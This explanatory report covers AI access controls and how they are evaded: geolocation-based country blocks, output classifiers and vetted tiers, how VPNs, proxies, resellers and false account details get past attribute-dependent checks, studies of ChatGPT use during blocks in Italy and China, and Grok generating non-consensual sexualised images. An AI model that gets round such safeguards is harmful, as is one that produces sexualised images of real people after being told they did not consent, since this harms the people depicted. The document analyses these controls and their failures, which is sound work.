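# Getting around access restrictions on hosted AI services, and how open-weight models differ

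## How a hosted AI service decides whom and what to answer

Most people who use AI models do so through a hosted service, where the model runs on computers belonging to its provider or a cloud company and users reach it over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such an open-weight model.

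A hosted provider can restrict use in two places. An access-point control checks the user's connection, and its result depends on who or where the user appears to be. A familiar example is the country block, which refuses the service, or one function of it, to users who appear to be in a given country. An output-side control checks what the model produces, before or after the user sees it. People get past access-point controls with VPNs, proxies, resellers and accounts opened under false details. Whether they also get past output-side controls depends on what information those controls use.

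### Where the request seems to come from

A request arrives with an IP address, the number to which the network sends the reply. The address does not contain a location, so several companies maintain databases that estimate one for each range of addresses. They combine registry records, routing data and measured signal delays, as *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) describes.

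The guess is usually right about the country but only rough about the town. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these databases with 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. The median error was 3–16 km on fixed lines and 179–207 km on mobile networks, where one range of addresses often serves a whole region. Yet each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Even in Asia, where more than half of the estimates were off by over 100 km, they were mostly in the right country.

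Marques and Gasser tested the same four companies another way. Signals travel no faster than light in a glass fibre, so the time an address takes to reply to a device at a known position sets a maximum distance between the two. The test can therefore rule out a location but not confirm one. On 30 June 2026, the companies' country estimates passed for 93.6–98.7% of addresses in the older format, IPv4, and 80.7–89.0% in the newer one, IPv6. Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo, the company that scored best. Their sample includes many routers and servers, which people don't use to chat with AI, so the figures from Nabi and colleagues are probably closer to what an AI provider sees.

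Country blocks, then, seldom fail because of bad databases. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that looked like shared or VPN connections before counting, so their result describes people who connect directly. For everyone else, the database may place the address correctly while the user is somewhere else. The rules concern the user's own location. In a 2025 help text, Anthropic limited its Claude.ai website to customers "physically located" in a supported region, but an address can establish only where the connection appears to start.

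OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it supports and treats everywhere else as unsupported. According to its *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, OpenAI can refuse a user at sign-up or when they create an API key. It can also refuse individual requests. Legitimate customers are sometimes blocked too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns account holders that they may lose access while travelling and that the block sometimes persists after they return home.

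### Account, payment, age and key

The provider also checks several facts about the account, separately from the connection. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. Anthropic tells customers to use a billing address that matches their payment method's country of origin. OpenAI ties phone verification to an account's first API key. Ownership can also matter. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) addresses companies from restricted regions that obtain access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

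Providers often have to estimate a user's age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, describes stricter thresholds on sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18.

Software that calls the model directly, without the chat website, identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that links each request to an account. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists separate refusals for an incorrect key and an unsupported country, so a valid key does not get around the location restriction. The key doesn't show who is using it, but a customer can register the IP addresses it will send requests from, and OpenAI will then reject the key from any other address.

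### What happens to the text

After the service admits a request, further controls apply to its content. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers around it, and detection afterwards.

The developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. The training includes attempts to trick the model, so that it keeps refusing under pressure. OpenAI tested these refusals without the surrounding classifiers, using cyberattack requests designed to get past earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so neither figure is a refusal rate for ordinary traffic.

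A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks every conversation for biological or cyber subject matter and sends relevant ones to a slower model, which decides where the answer falls in a list of harms and can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the model's internal activity as it writes. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a further check either clears the response or ends it.

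Anthropic's system divides the work in a similar way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches as the model produces it. It reads the answer together with the prompt because an answer can look harmless on its own. This classifier used about 50% more computation than the company's previous safeguards, so the team put a lighter classifier in front to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to the original one. In the final version, the front stage is a probe of Claude's internal activations that needs very little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

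The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attack testing, nobody found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper, written entirely by Anthropic employees, also reports that experts outside the paid testing programme did find such methods against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

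The last layer is account review, which exists because some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. For example, OpenAI describes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful. An account that crosses a risk threshold at OpenAI goes to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human. OpenAI may then monitor it more closely, switch it to a stricter configuration, cut it off from the most sensitive capabilities, or ban it.

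### What a VPN, a proxy and a reseller change

A VPN routes a user's traffic through another computer, so the user appears to be where that computer is. It changes the IP address and little else, so the AI service still receives the same account, payment record, API key and prompt. Other evidence of the user's location can also remain. *Geo-Blocking Explained 2026* (Gray, 2026), a consumer guide that also recommends VPNs, lists the position a phone reports, signal delays that do not fit the claimed country, and the billing country. That list covers websites in general, and a given AI service may use only some of these signals.

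A proxy is any intermediary that passes requests on in its own name. A VPN changes the apparent address in the same way, but the term proxy covers a wider range of arrangements, including intermediaries that open the request, read it and could change it before sending it on. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*, a 2025 study of where European data travels, provides evidence of how reliably a proxy can shift an apparent location. The researchers sent requests through a commercial proxy network to a web server at Northeastern University and looked up the addresses that arrived. A geolocation database put the address in the intended country and on the intended network in 2,314 cases. There were five exceptions, and the country was wrong in only three of them. The researchers caution that such databases contain errors, but this matters little for a country block, because a provider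 that relies on the same kind of database would make the same mistakes.

An unauthorised reseller sells access to a provider's model through its own accounts. The provider sees the reseller's location, account, payment details and key instead of the user's, and may have no sign that another person exists. OpenAI warns that either accessing its service from an unsupported place or "offering access" there may lead to suspension.

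| What reaches the provider | VPN | Proxy | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent location | The VPN computer's | The proxy's | The reseller's |
| Account, payment and key | The user's | The user's, unless the proxy supplies its own | The reseller's |
| Age or vetted status on file | The user's | The user's, unless the proxy supplies its own account | The reseller's |
| Prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the intermediary edits it | Unchanged, unless the reseller edits it |

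The bottom row matters most for output-side controls. Whichever route the user takes, the prompt still has to reach the model and the answer has to pass back through the provider's classifiers.

### Filters that depend on who is asking

The rule D(request, answer, attributes) represents the provider's decision about an answer, and its value is either "deliver" or "withhold". The attributes are what the provider believes about the user's country, age, vetted status and perhaps account history. A filter is attribute-independent if the value of D for a given request and answer is the same whatever the attributes are. It is attribute-dependent if, for at least some requests, changing an attribute changes the value.

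Take an invented case. Betting advice is legal in Norland and illegal in Sudland. A man in Sudland asks a chatbot to suggest three bets on Saturday's football, first over his ordinary connection and then through a VPN computer in Norland. The provider might have adopted either of two rules:

- D₁: withhold any answer that contains betting tips.
- D₂: withhold any answer that contains betting tips if the user's country is Sudland.

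| The same prompt, sent by the same man | Under D₁ | Under D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent country: Sudland | Withheld | Withheld |
| Apparent country: Norland | Withheld | Delivered |

D₁ doesn't use the country, so a false one makes no difference. Under D₂, the man can get betting tips even if the classifier recognises them perfectly, because the error occurred earlier, when the provider looked up his address. A false attribute works only if the check accepts it and D gives different values for the true and false attributes. If the provider took the country from the billing record instead, the VPN alone would not meet the first condition. A Norlander on holiday in Sudland would then also get betting tips, which Sudland's law might not permit.

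Filters like D₁ are the simplest, and providers come close to using them for the gravest subjects, but a single limit for everyone is bound to be wrong for someone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and proposes making user verification part of the safety decision. This should reduce refusals of legitimate users and stop more of the attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The paper acknowledges one drawback: if verification relies on certificates that some countries do not issue, legitimate researchers there would be shut out.

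OpenAI already runs a version of vetted access, which loosens output limits for customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Its programme for security work includes a tier called Daybreak Blue. One of OpenAI's tests asks the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program demonstrating that a software flaw is usable. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Whether the model does this work therefore depends almost entirely on the check of a customer's status.

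If a share e of unvetted users obtained that status falsely, the group's average completion rate would be 2.4% + e × 89.6 percentage points. If one user in twenty did so, the average would be about 6.9%, but the rate for those users would be 92%. OpenAI limits the damage by applying part of the filter regardless of status. Daybreak Blue customers remain under monitoring, and in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even for them.

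An account's history is also an attribute, though a less obvious one than country or age. OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it assesses as higher risk, which requires it to recognize returning users. A false account, opened with untrue details or for a hidden user, prevents that recognition. The ordinary filters still apply to each message, but the old account's risk assessment doesn't carry over to the new one.

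### Four powers at the access point

Every request to a hosted AI service passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse the customer, filter the text going in or out, log the exchange, and revoke access later.

Intermediaries weaken these powers to different degrees. Refusal is weakened most, because it depends entirely on who the user appears to be. Filtering still works where the rule doesn't depend on who the user is. Logging continues, but requests sent through a reseller are logged as the reseller's. Anthropic stores customer data in the United States and may process it for safety-related review, which can reveal unusual activity in an account without identifying the person behind it. If the account belongs to a reseller, revoking it cuts off the reseller and all its customers at once. For legitimate businesses that serve many people through one account, OpenAI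 offers a field for an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. This depends on the business filling in the field honestly, which an unauthorised reseller has every reason not to do.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all four powers over that copy. It does not see the requests, so it cannot refuse, filter or log them, and it has no connection to cut. The filters are separate from the model. In OpenAI's testing, SecureBio measured Astra's biological capabilities with the production classifiers switched off, to see the most the model could do. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also run the model without the classifiers. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra and monitors for attempts to steal them. The refusals trained into a published model come with the file, but the person who downloads it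 can train the model further.

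## Country blocks on ChatGPT, in Italy and in science

The simplest way for a provider to refuse access is to block its whole service in a country. Researchers have measured how well two such blocks worked in ChatGPT's early days. Economists studied Italy, where OpenAI withdrew the chatbot for four weeks in 2023 after a regulator's order. Another team studied preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, from China, Russia, Iran and other countries that OpenAI did not serve.

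### Italy's order and OpenAI's withdrawal

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, opened an urgent inquiry into ChatGPT after a leak of users' personal data and chat queries, and issued a temporary limitation order on 30 March 2023. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, summarise its four findings. OpenAI gave no privacy notice to the people whose data it collected. It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT's information about people was sometimes false. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13. The authority found breaches of five articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

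The order limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. It did not itself require a country block, but a hosted chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so in practice OpenAI had little choice but to stop serving Italy. On 1 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

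Negotiations began within days. The authority's commissioners met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, and OpenAI then wrote to offer cooperation and ask for the order to be lifted. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions:

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training | 30 April |
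| Let people object to its use of data about them obtained from third parties | 30 April |
| Let people correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or have it erased | 30 April |
| Show the privacy notice at sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April |
| Let users object to training on their own chats, if it claimed a "legitimate interest" in such training | 30 April |
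| Ask every user for an age and turn away minors | 30 April |
| Submit a plan for proper age verification, to begin by 30 September | 31 May |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |

The authority agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven requirements. Five of them covered people "connecting from Italy" or described in similar terms, so they depended on the same evidence as the block itself. An Italian who started using a VPN in early April and kept using it might never have seen the age question. Users could also easily lie about their age, because the check relied on what they typed in.

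ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023 (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). OpenAI offered its new form for opting out of training to all European users (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, continued its investigation and issued its final decision on OpenAI on 2 November 2024, again listing the missing age filter among the original grounds (Garante Privacy, 2024). In 2025 it also acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

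### What Italian programmers did during the block

Because the block began suddenly, economists could use it as a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the public activity of 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with that of 6,407 users in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the same days. This removes the influence of anything that affected all three countries equally.

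Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user published a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download, on a given day. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the block lowered the daily chance of a release by 1.2 percentage points. The average chance was 2.4%, so they put the fall in output at "around 50%".

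That figure is imprecise and represents a small number of cases. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so over two days the effect amounts to about 23 fewer cases of a user publishing a release. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, or from a tenth to nine-tenths of normal releases. Three broader measures of activity, including the total number of actions on the site, showed no statistically significant change, and neither did releases by users without a listed organisation. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at administrative actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, and found no effect there.

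They also report that the fall came mainly from users with older accounts and users with few followers. The evidence on followers is weak, because the estimated fall is 1.1 points both for users with up to 15 followers and for users with more. The estimate for the second group is only less precise.

On 5, 6 and 11 April, the next working days in the data, the estimated loss was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers had found ways around the block, and that the time they spent looking caused the brief dip. To test this, they examined Google searches about VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides the origin of a connection by relaying it through several computers. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy built from other EU countries, weighted to match Italy's earlier pattern.

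Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52.2 points on Monday 3 April, on Google's normalised scale of 0 to 100%, and the effect faded over the next three days. The rise averaged 20.6 points over the week. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed, but use of Tor through entry points that the network does not list publicly rose by an average of about 9%.

The timing fits the explanation, but none of these figures measures ChatGPT use. Google's scale measures interest relative to other searches, so a rise of 52 points does not show how many people looked for a VPN. Some people probably searched because VPNs were in the news, or searched and gave up, while others already had a VPN and had no reason to search. The Tor figures are closer to measuring behaviour, but they cover all uses of Tor, and a percentage rise does not show how many people were involved. The study also did not connect any programmer's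 recovery to a VPN. Some may have gone back to working as they had five months earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the block. It also reports that searches for "VPN" rose during the block and returned to normal afterward, with the caveat that the search data cover all Italian internet users, not developers in particular. If some developers kept their access, the 8.7% is an average over those who lost ChatGPT and those who didn't.

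Suppose a share *c* of the developers got around the block and lost nothing, while the rest lost a fraction *L* of their output. The measured loss is then (1 − *c*) × *L*. Since the measured loss was 8.7%, *L* is 8.7% if nobody got around the block and 17.4% if half of them did. A small measured loss could therefore mean that many developers got around the block or that developers did not depend much on ChatGPT, and output data alone are not enough to tell which.

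### Traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers

Italy's block lasted four weeks, but scientists in China, Russia and Iran have had no official access since ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. At first, opening an account required both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, reasoned that if these restrictions worked, papers from the excluded countries should contain few signs of ChatGPT use.

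The team had no access to OpenAI's usage records, so they looked for signs of ChatGPT in the writing. GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT then in use, overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The team took abstracts from before the launch, had ChatGPT polish each one using one of six prompts, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. The classifier converts an abstract into a set of word weights, with rarer words counting for more. Four standard statistical methods each use these weights to estimate the probability that ChatGPT worked on the text. If the average of the four exceeds 0.5, the abstract counts as ChatGPT-assisted.

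Bao and colleagues then tested the classifier on abstracts it had not seen. For biology and medicine, it wrongly flagged 2.1% of the human-written abstracts and missed 3.7% of the polished ones. For arXiv, a preprint server strong in computing, mathematics and physics, the rates were 3.9% and 7.3%. They also tested it on 70 published papers whose authors had declared AI help with the writing. The classifier missed under 2% of those, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed 76%.

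The team applied the classifier to about 340,000 preprints from 2019 to March 2024. By August 2023, it labelled about 12.6% of new preprints as ChatGPT-assisted. The share was 22.29% for preprints from China and 11.07% for those from countries with official access. The gaps below come from a regression that adjusts for subject and month. Positive numbers mean more use in the excluded countries, and standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are in brackets.

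| Gap in percentage points | First ten weeks, to 5 February 2023 | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 (0.9) | +7.9 (0.7) |
| arXiv | −2.1 (1.3) | +2.2 (0.8) |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (1.1) | +2.2 (0.8) |

The researchers analyzed the first ten weeks separately because ChatGPT then had no major public competitor. A flagged abstract from after that period might have come from another model, though ChatGPT accounted for around nine-tenths of Google searches for such models in 2023–24, and the main Western alternatives had similar country limits. The gap between China and the permitted countries already existed when China's first major approved chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

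Ordinary classifier errors can't account for the gap. If *s* is the true share of assisted abstracts, *f* the false alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, the share the classifier flags is *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*. Solving for *s* with the arXiv error rates, the worse of the two sets, turns 22.29% into about 20.7% and 11.07% into about 8.1%, which slightly widens the gap. Errors could produce the gap only if the classifier misclassified Chinese abstracts much more often than others.

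In biology and medicine, the detector flagged 2.35% of abstracts from excluded countries and 2.01% from permitted ones before ChatGPT existed. On arXiv it flagged 2.77% and 4.45%, a difference that works against the finding of higher use in excluded countries. These results show well enough that the detector was not biased against non-native English in text written before 2022, but they cannot rule out differences in how people used ChatGPT afterwards. All six training requests asked ChatGPT to polish or rewrite an existing abstract, and someone who drafted in Chinese and asked for a translation might have produced a different mix of words. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their requests may be unrepresentative, and that scientists in permitted countries may have used ChatGPT for tasks other than abstracts, which the method would miss.

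Many scientists in China were very probably using ChatGPT, or something much like it, while OpenAI refused to serve their country. It is harder to show that the block made no difference, because nobody can observe how much they would have used ChatGPT without it. Demand in China may have been unusually high, since a tool that polishes English is more useful to scientists writing in a second language. The table addresses this by comparing China with other Asian countries, such as South Korea, where scientists face the same language problem. But demand also depends on pressure to publish and the number of computing papers, which vary between countries, and the regression adjusts only for the number of computing papers.

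The first ten weeks are the cleanest test of ChatGPT itself, but they contain little information. The regression's baseline for an ordinary biology preprint at the start of that period was 2.6%, barely above the 2.0% the classifier had flagged before ChatGPT existed. Almost nobody in either group was using ChatGPT on abstracts yet, so a block could have reduced use very little. The appendix gives slightly different results for arXiv than the main text. The main analysis counts a preprint as coming from an excluded country only if all its authors worked in one. When preprints were assigned by their first or last author instead, use on arXiv in the first weeks was 2.5 or 2.9 points lower in excluded countries, and both differences were statistically significant. Most of that probably reflects the classifier, which had flagged fewer abstracts from those countries all along, but a small early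 effect of the block remains possible.

The measure also records whether an author used ChatGPT on an abstract, but not how often they used it overall. A scientist who borrowed a colleague's account once a month could look the same as one who used ChatGPT every day. A block that halved usage might therefore not change the share of abstracts that show ChatGPT use at all.

Bao and colleagues warn against applying the result to other people. Scientists may be more skilled at finding workarounds than other workers, and more motivated, because they need to publish in English. The programmers in the Italian study had similar advantages. Bao and colleagues cite evidence on digital piracy which suggests that restrictions make access difficult enough to deter casual users but not professionals. If AI services follow the same pattern, both studies covered the people a block is least likely to stop.

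OpenAI was still detecting traffic from China, and on 9 July 2024, after the preprints in the study had appeared, it took further measures against API requests from unsupported places. The study therefore measured an earlier and probably looser block than the one scientists face now.

### OpenAI's list today

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, among other places. It lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions"; when OpenAI first made ChatGPT available there in February 2023, it excluded the territories under Russian occupation. OpenAI's API list omits the same places, as well as some small territories where ChatGPT is available, such as Greenland and Bermuda.

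The list of supported countries has grown since ChatGPT's launch. Saudi Arabia joined in August 2023, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon followed that November. Comparing the same country before and after it gained access might have been a better test than comparing China with South Korea. But China, Russia and Iran, which produced nearly all the preprints from excluded countries, have not gained access.

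OpenAI's list of supported countries gives no reason for any omission, and a change in sanctions doesn't automatically alter it. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user argued that the United States had lifted its comprehensive embargo in December 2025 and asked OpenAI to add Syria. The country was still not on the list in June 2026.

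OpenAI also does business with places that the list leaves off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries* confirms that people in mainland China and Hong Kong cannot use ChatGPT. Companies based there can still buy advertisements shown to ChatGPT users elsewhere, and Hong Kong is one of the 44 markets where OpenAI has appointed a partner to sell them.

The rules depend on a person's current location, not their nationality or the country where they opened the account, so travellers can lose access. OpenAI offers to help people who can no longer use the service cancel their subscriptions (*I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*). The error can persist after a traveller returns home, so OpenAI's check probably sometimes uses information stored on the device as well as the current IP address.

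Governments can add their own restrictions to OpenAI's or help people get around them. Users in China face a government restriction as well as OpenAI's. Iran's communications ministry had arranged a way around OpenAI's block within the country's network infrastructure, which let Iranians use the ChatGPT app without restriction, according to Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), a Persian-language report that draws on the Iranian agency Fars. The workaround apparently stopped working in October 2026, and users began to see a message that their country was not supported.

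A workaround for a whole country is convenient, but it can fail for all its users at once. It is unclear whether this one did. Tabnak's *دسترسی کاربران ایرانی به ChatGPT مختل شد*, another Iranian report, cautions that the message alone did not prove a new OpenAI policy and that there was too little evidence to conclude that every Iranian user had lost access. Outages in Russia are similarly hard to explain. Antipov (2026), in *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT*, described complaints from several Russian regions in September at a time when OpenAI had no worldwide failure. A user who sees only that the page won't load can't tell which side closed the connection.

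### Friction, payment and compliance

A block still burdens users who can get around it. The Italian programmers may have lost a couple of days' work finding alternatives, and VPN companies were already selling one. Scientists in excluded countries rely on a market in accounts, phone numbers and intermediary servers, and some buy resold access. These arrangements cost money, can stop without notice, and put the user's account at risk.

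The risk of suspension may deter people even when the reason for a closure is unclear. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), published in November by the Russian technology site iXBT, described a wave of complaints from users who had lost their accounts and chat histories without warning. Some had been paying $200 a month. One suspected that his VPN connections through several countries had caused the closure, but nobody has confirmed this, and OpenAI had not explained the closures. Using a VPN does not by itself prove a violation.

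Payment is harder to disguise than location. A subscriber in Moscow needs both a connection that appears to come from a supported country and a payment method from one. Some people therefore stay on the free version, and others use intermediaries. OpenAI either loses their subscriptions or receives the money through someone else's account.

A block can achieve a regulator's aim even if many people get around it. The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and went without that market until it made changes. Within a month Italians had a privacy notice, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and a basic age check. VPN use in the meantime did little to reduce the pressure, because it was on the company rather than its users.

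The order also aimed to protect people during the investigation, and evasion mattered more to that aim. An Italian child who reached ChatGPT through a VPN in April 2023 faced no age check, and OpenAI still processed whatever the child typed. The company could say that it had stopped serving Italy, but it could not know how many Italians still used ChatGPT.

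## Grok's country-by-country limits on sexualised images

OpenAI's country blocks deny access to the whole service. In January 2026, the social network X announced a narrower restriction on its chatbot, Grok. People everywhere could keep using Grok, but it would not generate certain images for users in countries where those images are illegal. This is an output-side control that depends on the user's country, like the invented rule D₂ for betting tips in Sudland.

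Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceXAI. The limits differed between the three ways of using Grok. People can mention its account in a public post on X and get a public reply, chat with it inside X, or use the separate Grok app or Grok.com.

### What Grok produced, and how much

*Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) traces the episode to Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode", and dates the surge in sexualised images to late December 2025. Users gave Grok a photo of a real person and a short instruction, and Grok returned an image of the person undressed or in a sexualised pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) recounts that some of the people in the photos were children. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that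 simple, direct requests were enough to produce such images.

Three organisations estimated the scale from images the Grok account posted on X.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a foundation-funded research group | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 images | 53% |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
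| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH sampled 20,000 images, labelled them with AI-assisted analysis, and counted 12,995 as sexualised. It then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X in the period. If the sample was random, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. Labelling errors could be much larger.

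The New York Times (2026) called its estimate conservative. Its figures imply a total of about 4.4 million posts, close to the CCDH's total, so most of the gap between its 1.8 million and the CCDH's 3 million must come from what each counted as sexualised and from the newspaper counting only women.

The numbers for children are less certain. The CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Scaled up, that gives about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" treats a central estimate as a minimum. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, estimated that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model judged the ages from appearance, which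 is unreliable for people close to 18, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

None of the totals is a count of victims, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. The totals also leave out anything that people made in the Grok app or on Grok.com and did not post to X.

### From a paywall to a country rule

X's first response, on 9 January, was to restrict image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and concluded that X had put a price on the feature without removing it. TechSpot (2026) reports that the paywall stopped only free users who addressed the Grok account in public replies. The same editing tool remained available elsewhere on X, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

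Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok altogether. Both called pornographic material unacceptable, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Philippines also blocked Grok. In these cases governments blocked the service, whereas OpenAI had itself withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy.

On 14 January, X announced three measures. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) and DW quote the wording, which applied to the different ways of using Grok as follows:

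| Measure | Grok account on X | Chat with Grok inside X | Grok app and Grok.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing of photos of real people into revealing clothing | Everywhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear "and similar attire" | Where illegal | Where illegal | Not mentioned |
| Image creation and editing for paying subscribers only | Everywhere | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

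The first two measures overlap, and The Record found it unclear what each one prevented. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reads them as a worldwide ban on altering existing photos and a country-specific ban on generating new images.

X confirmed that the United Kingdom was one of the countries where it considered the images illegal, because British law makes it a crime to create such images without consent. It did not name any others, so users and regulators elsewhere could not tell from the announcement whether their country was included.

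Officials mostly welcomed the announcement. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the change "a welcome development", and the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, said it would assess the change carefully.

### What testers found

AI Forensics found that the share of the public Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. The paywall probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Excluding free users reduces the number of images, but it reduces the revealing share only if free users asked for such images more often than subscribers did. Most of the measurement period also came before X's announcement late on 14 January, so X had probably already tightened its filters.

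Results elsewhere were much worse:

- The Verge, a technology news site, found that people in the UK could still undress women in photos using free accounts on X's apps and websites, TechSpot reports. Whether Grok refused often depended on the wording of the request.
- A Verge reporter then tested photos of himself. Grok undressed him in its app, in the chat inside X and on its website, where he didn't even need an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.
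- The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still edit images on X.
- AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok.com and the app produced far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, the group was still finding Grok Imagine output that appeared to show minors.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes the largest structured test, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and the UK submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked Grok to make them sexually provocative or humiliating, often inventing a story in which the person in the photo had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporter had warned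 Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that the purpose was to degrade them.

The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters couldn't tell whether Grok had changed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in ten. The first round also overlapped with X's announcement, so Reuters may have sent some prompts before the new limits took effect. Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. The others included error messages, missing responses and pictures of different people, and may not have been deliberate refusals.

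In the Reuters test, Grok often produced sexualised images even after being told clearly that the person in the photo had not consented. Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce them, so the test does not measure how often Grok broke laws that cover only those images.

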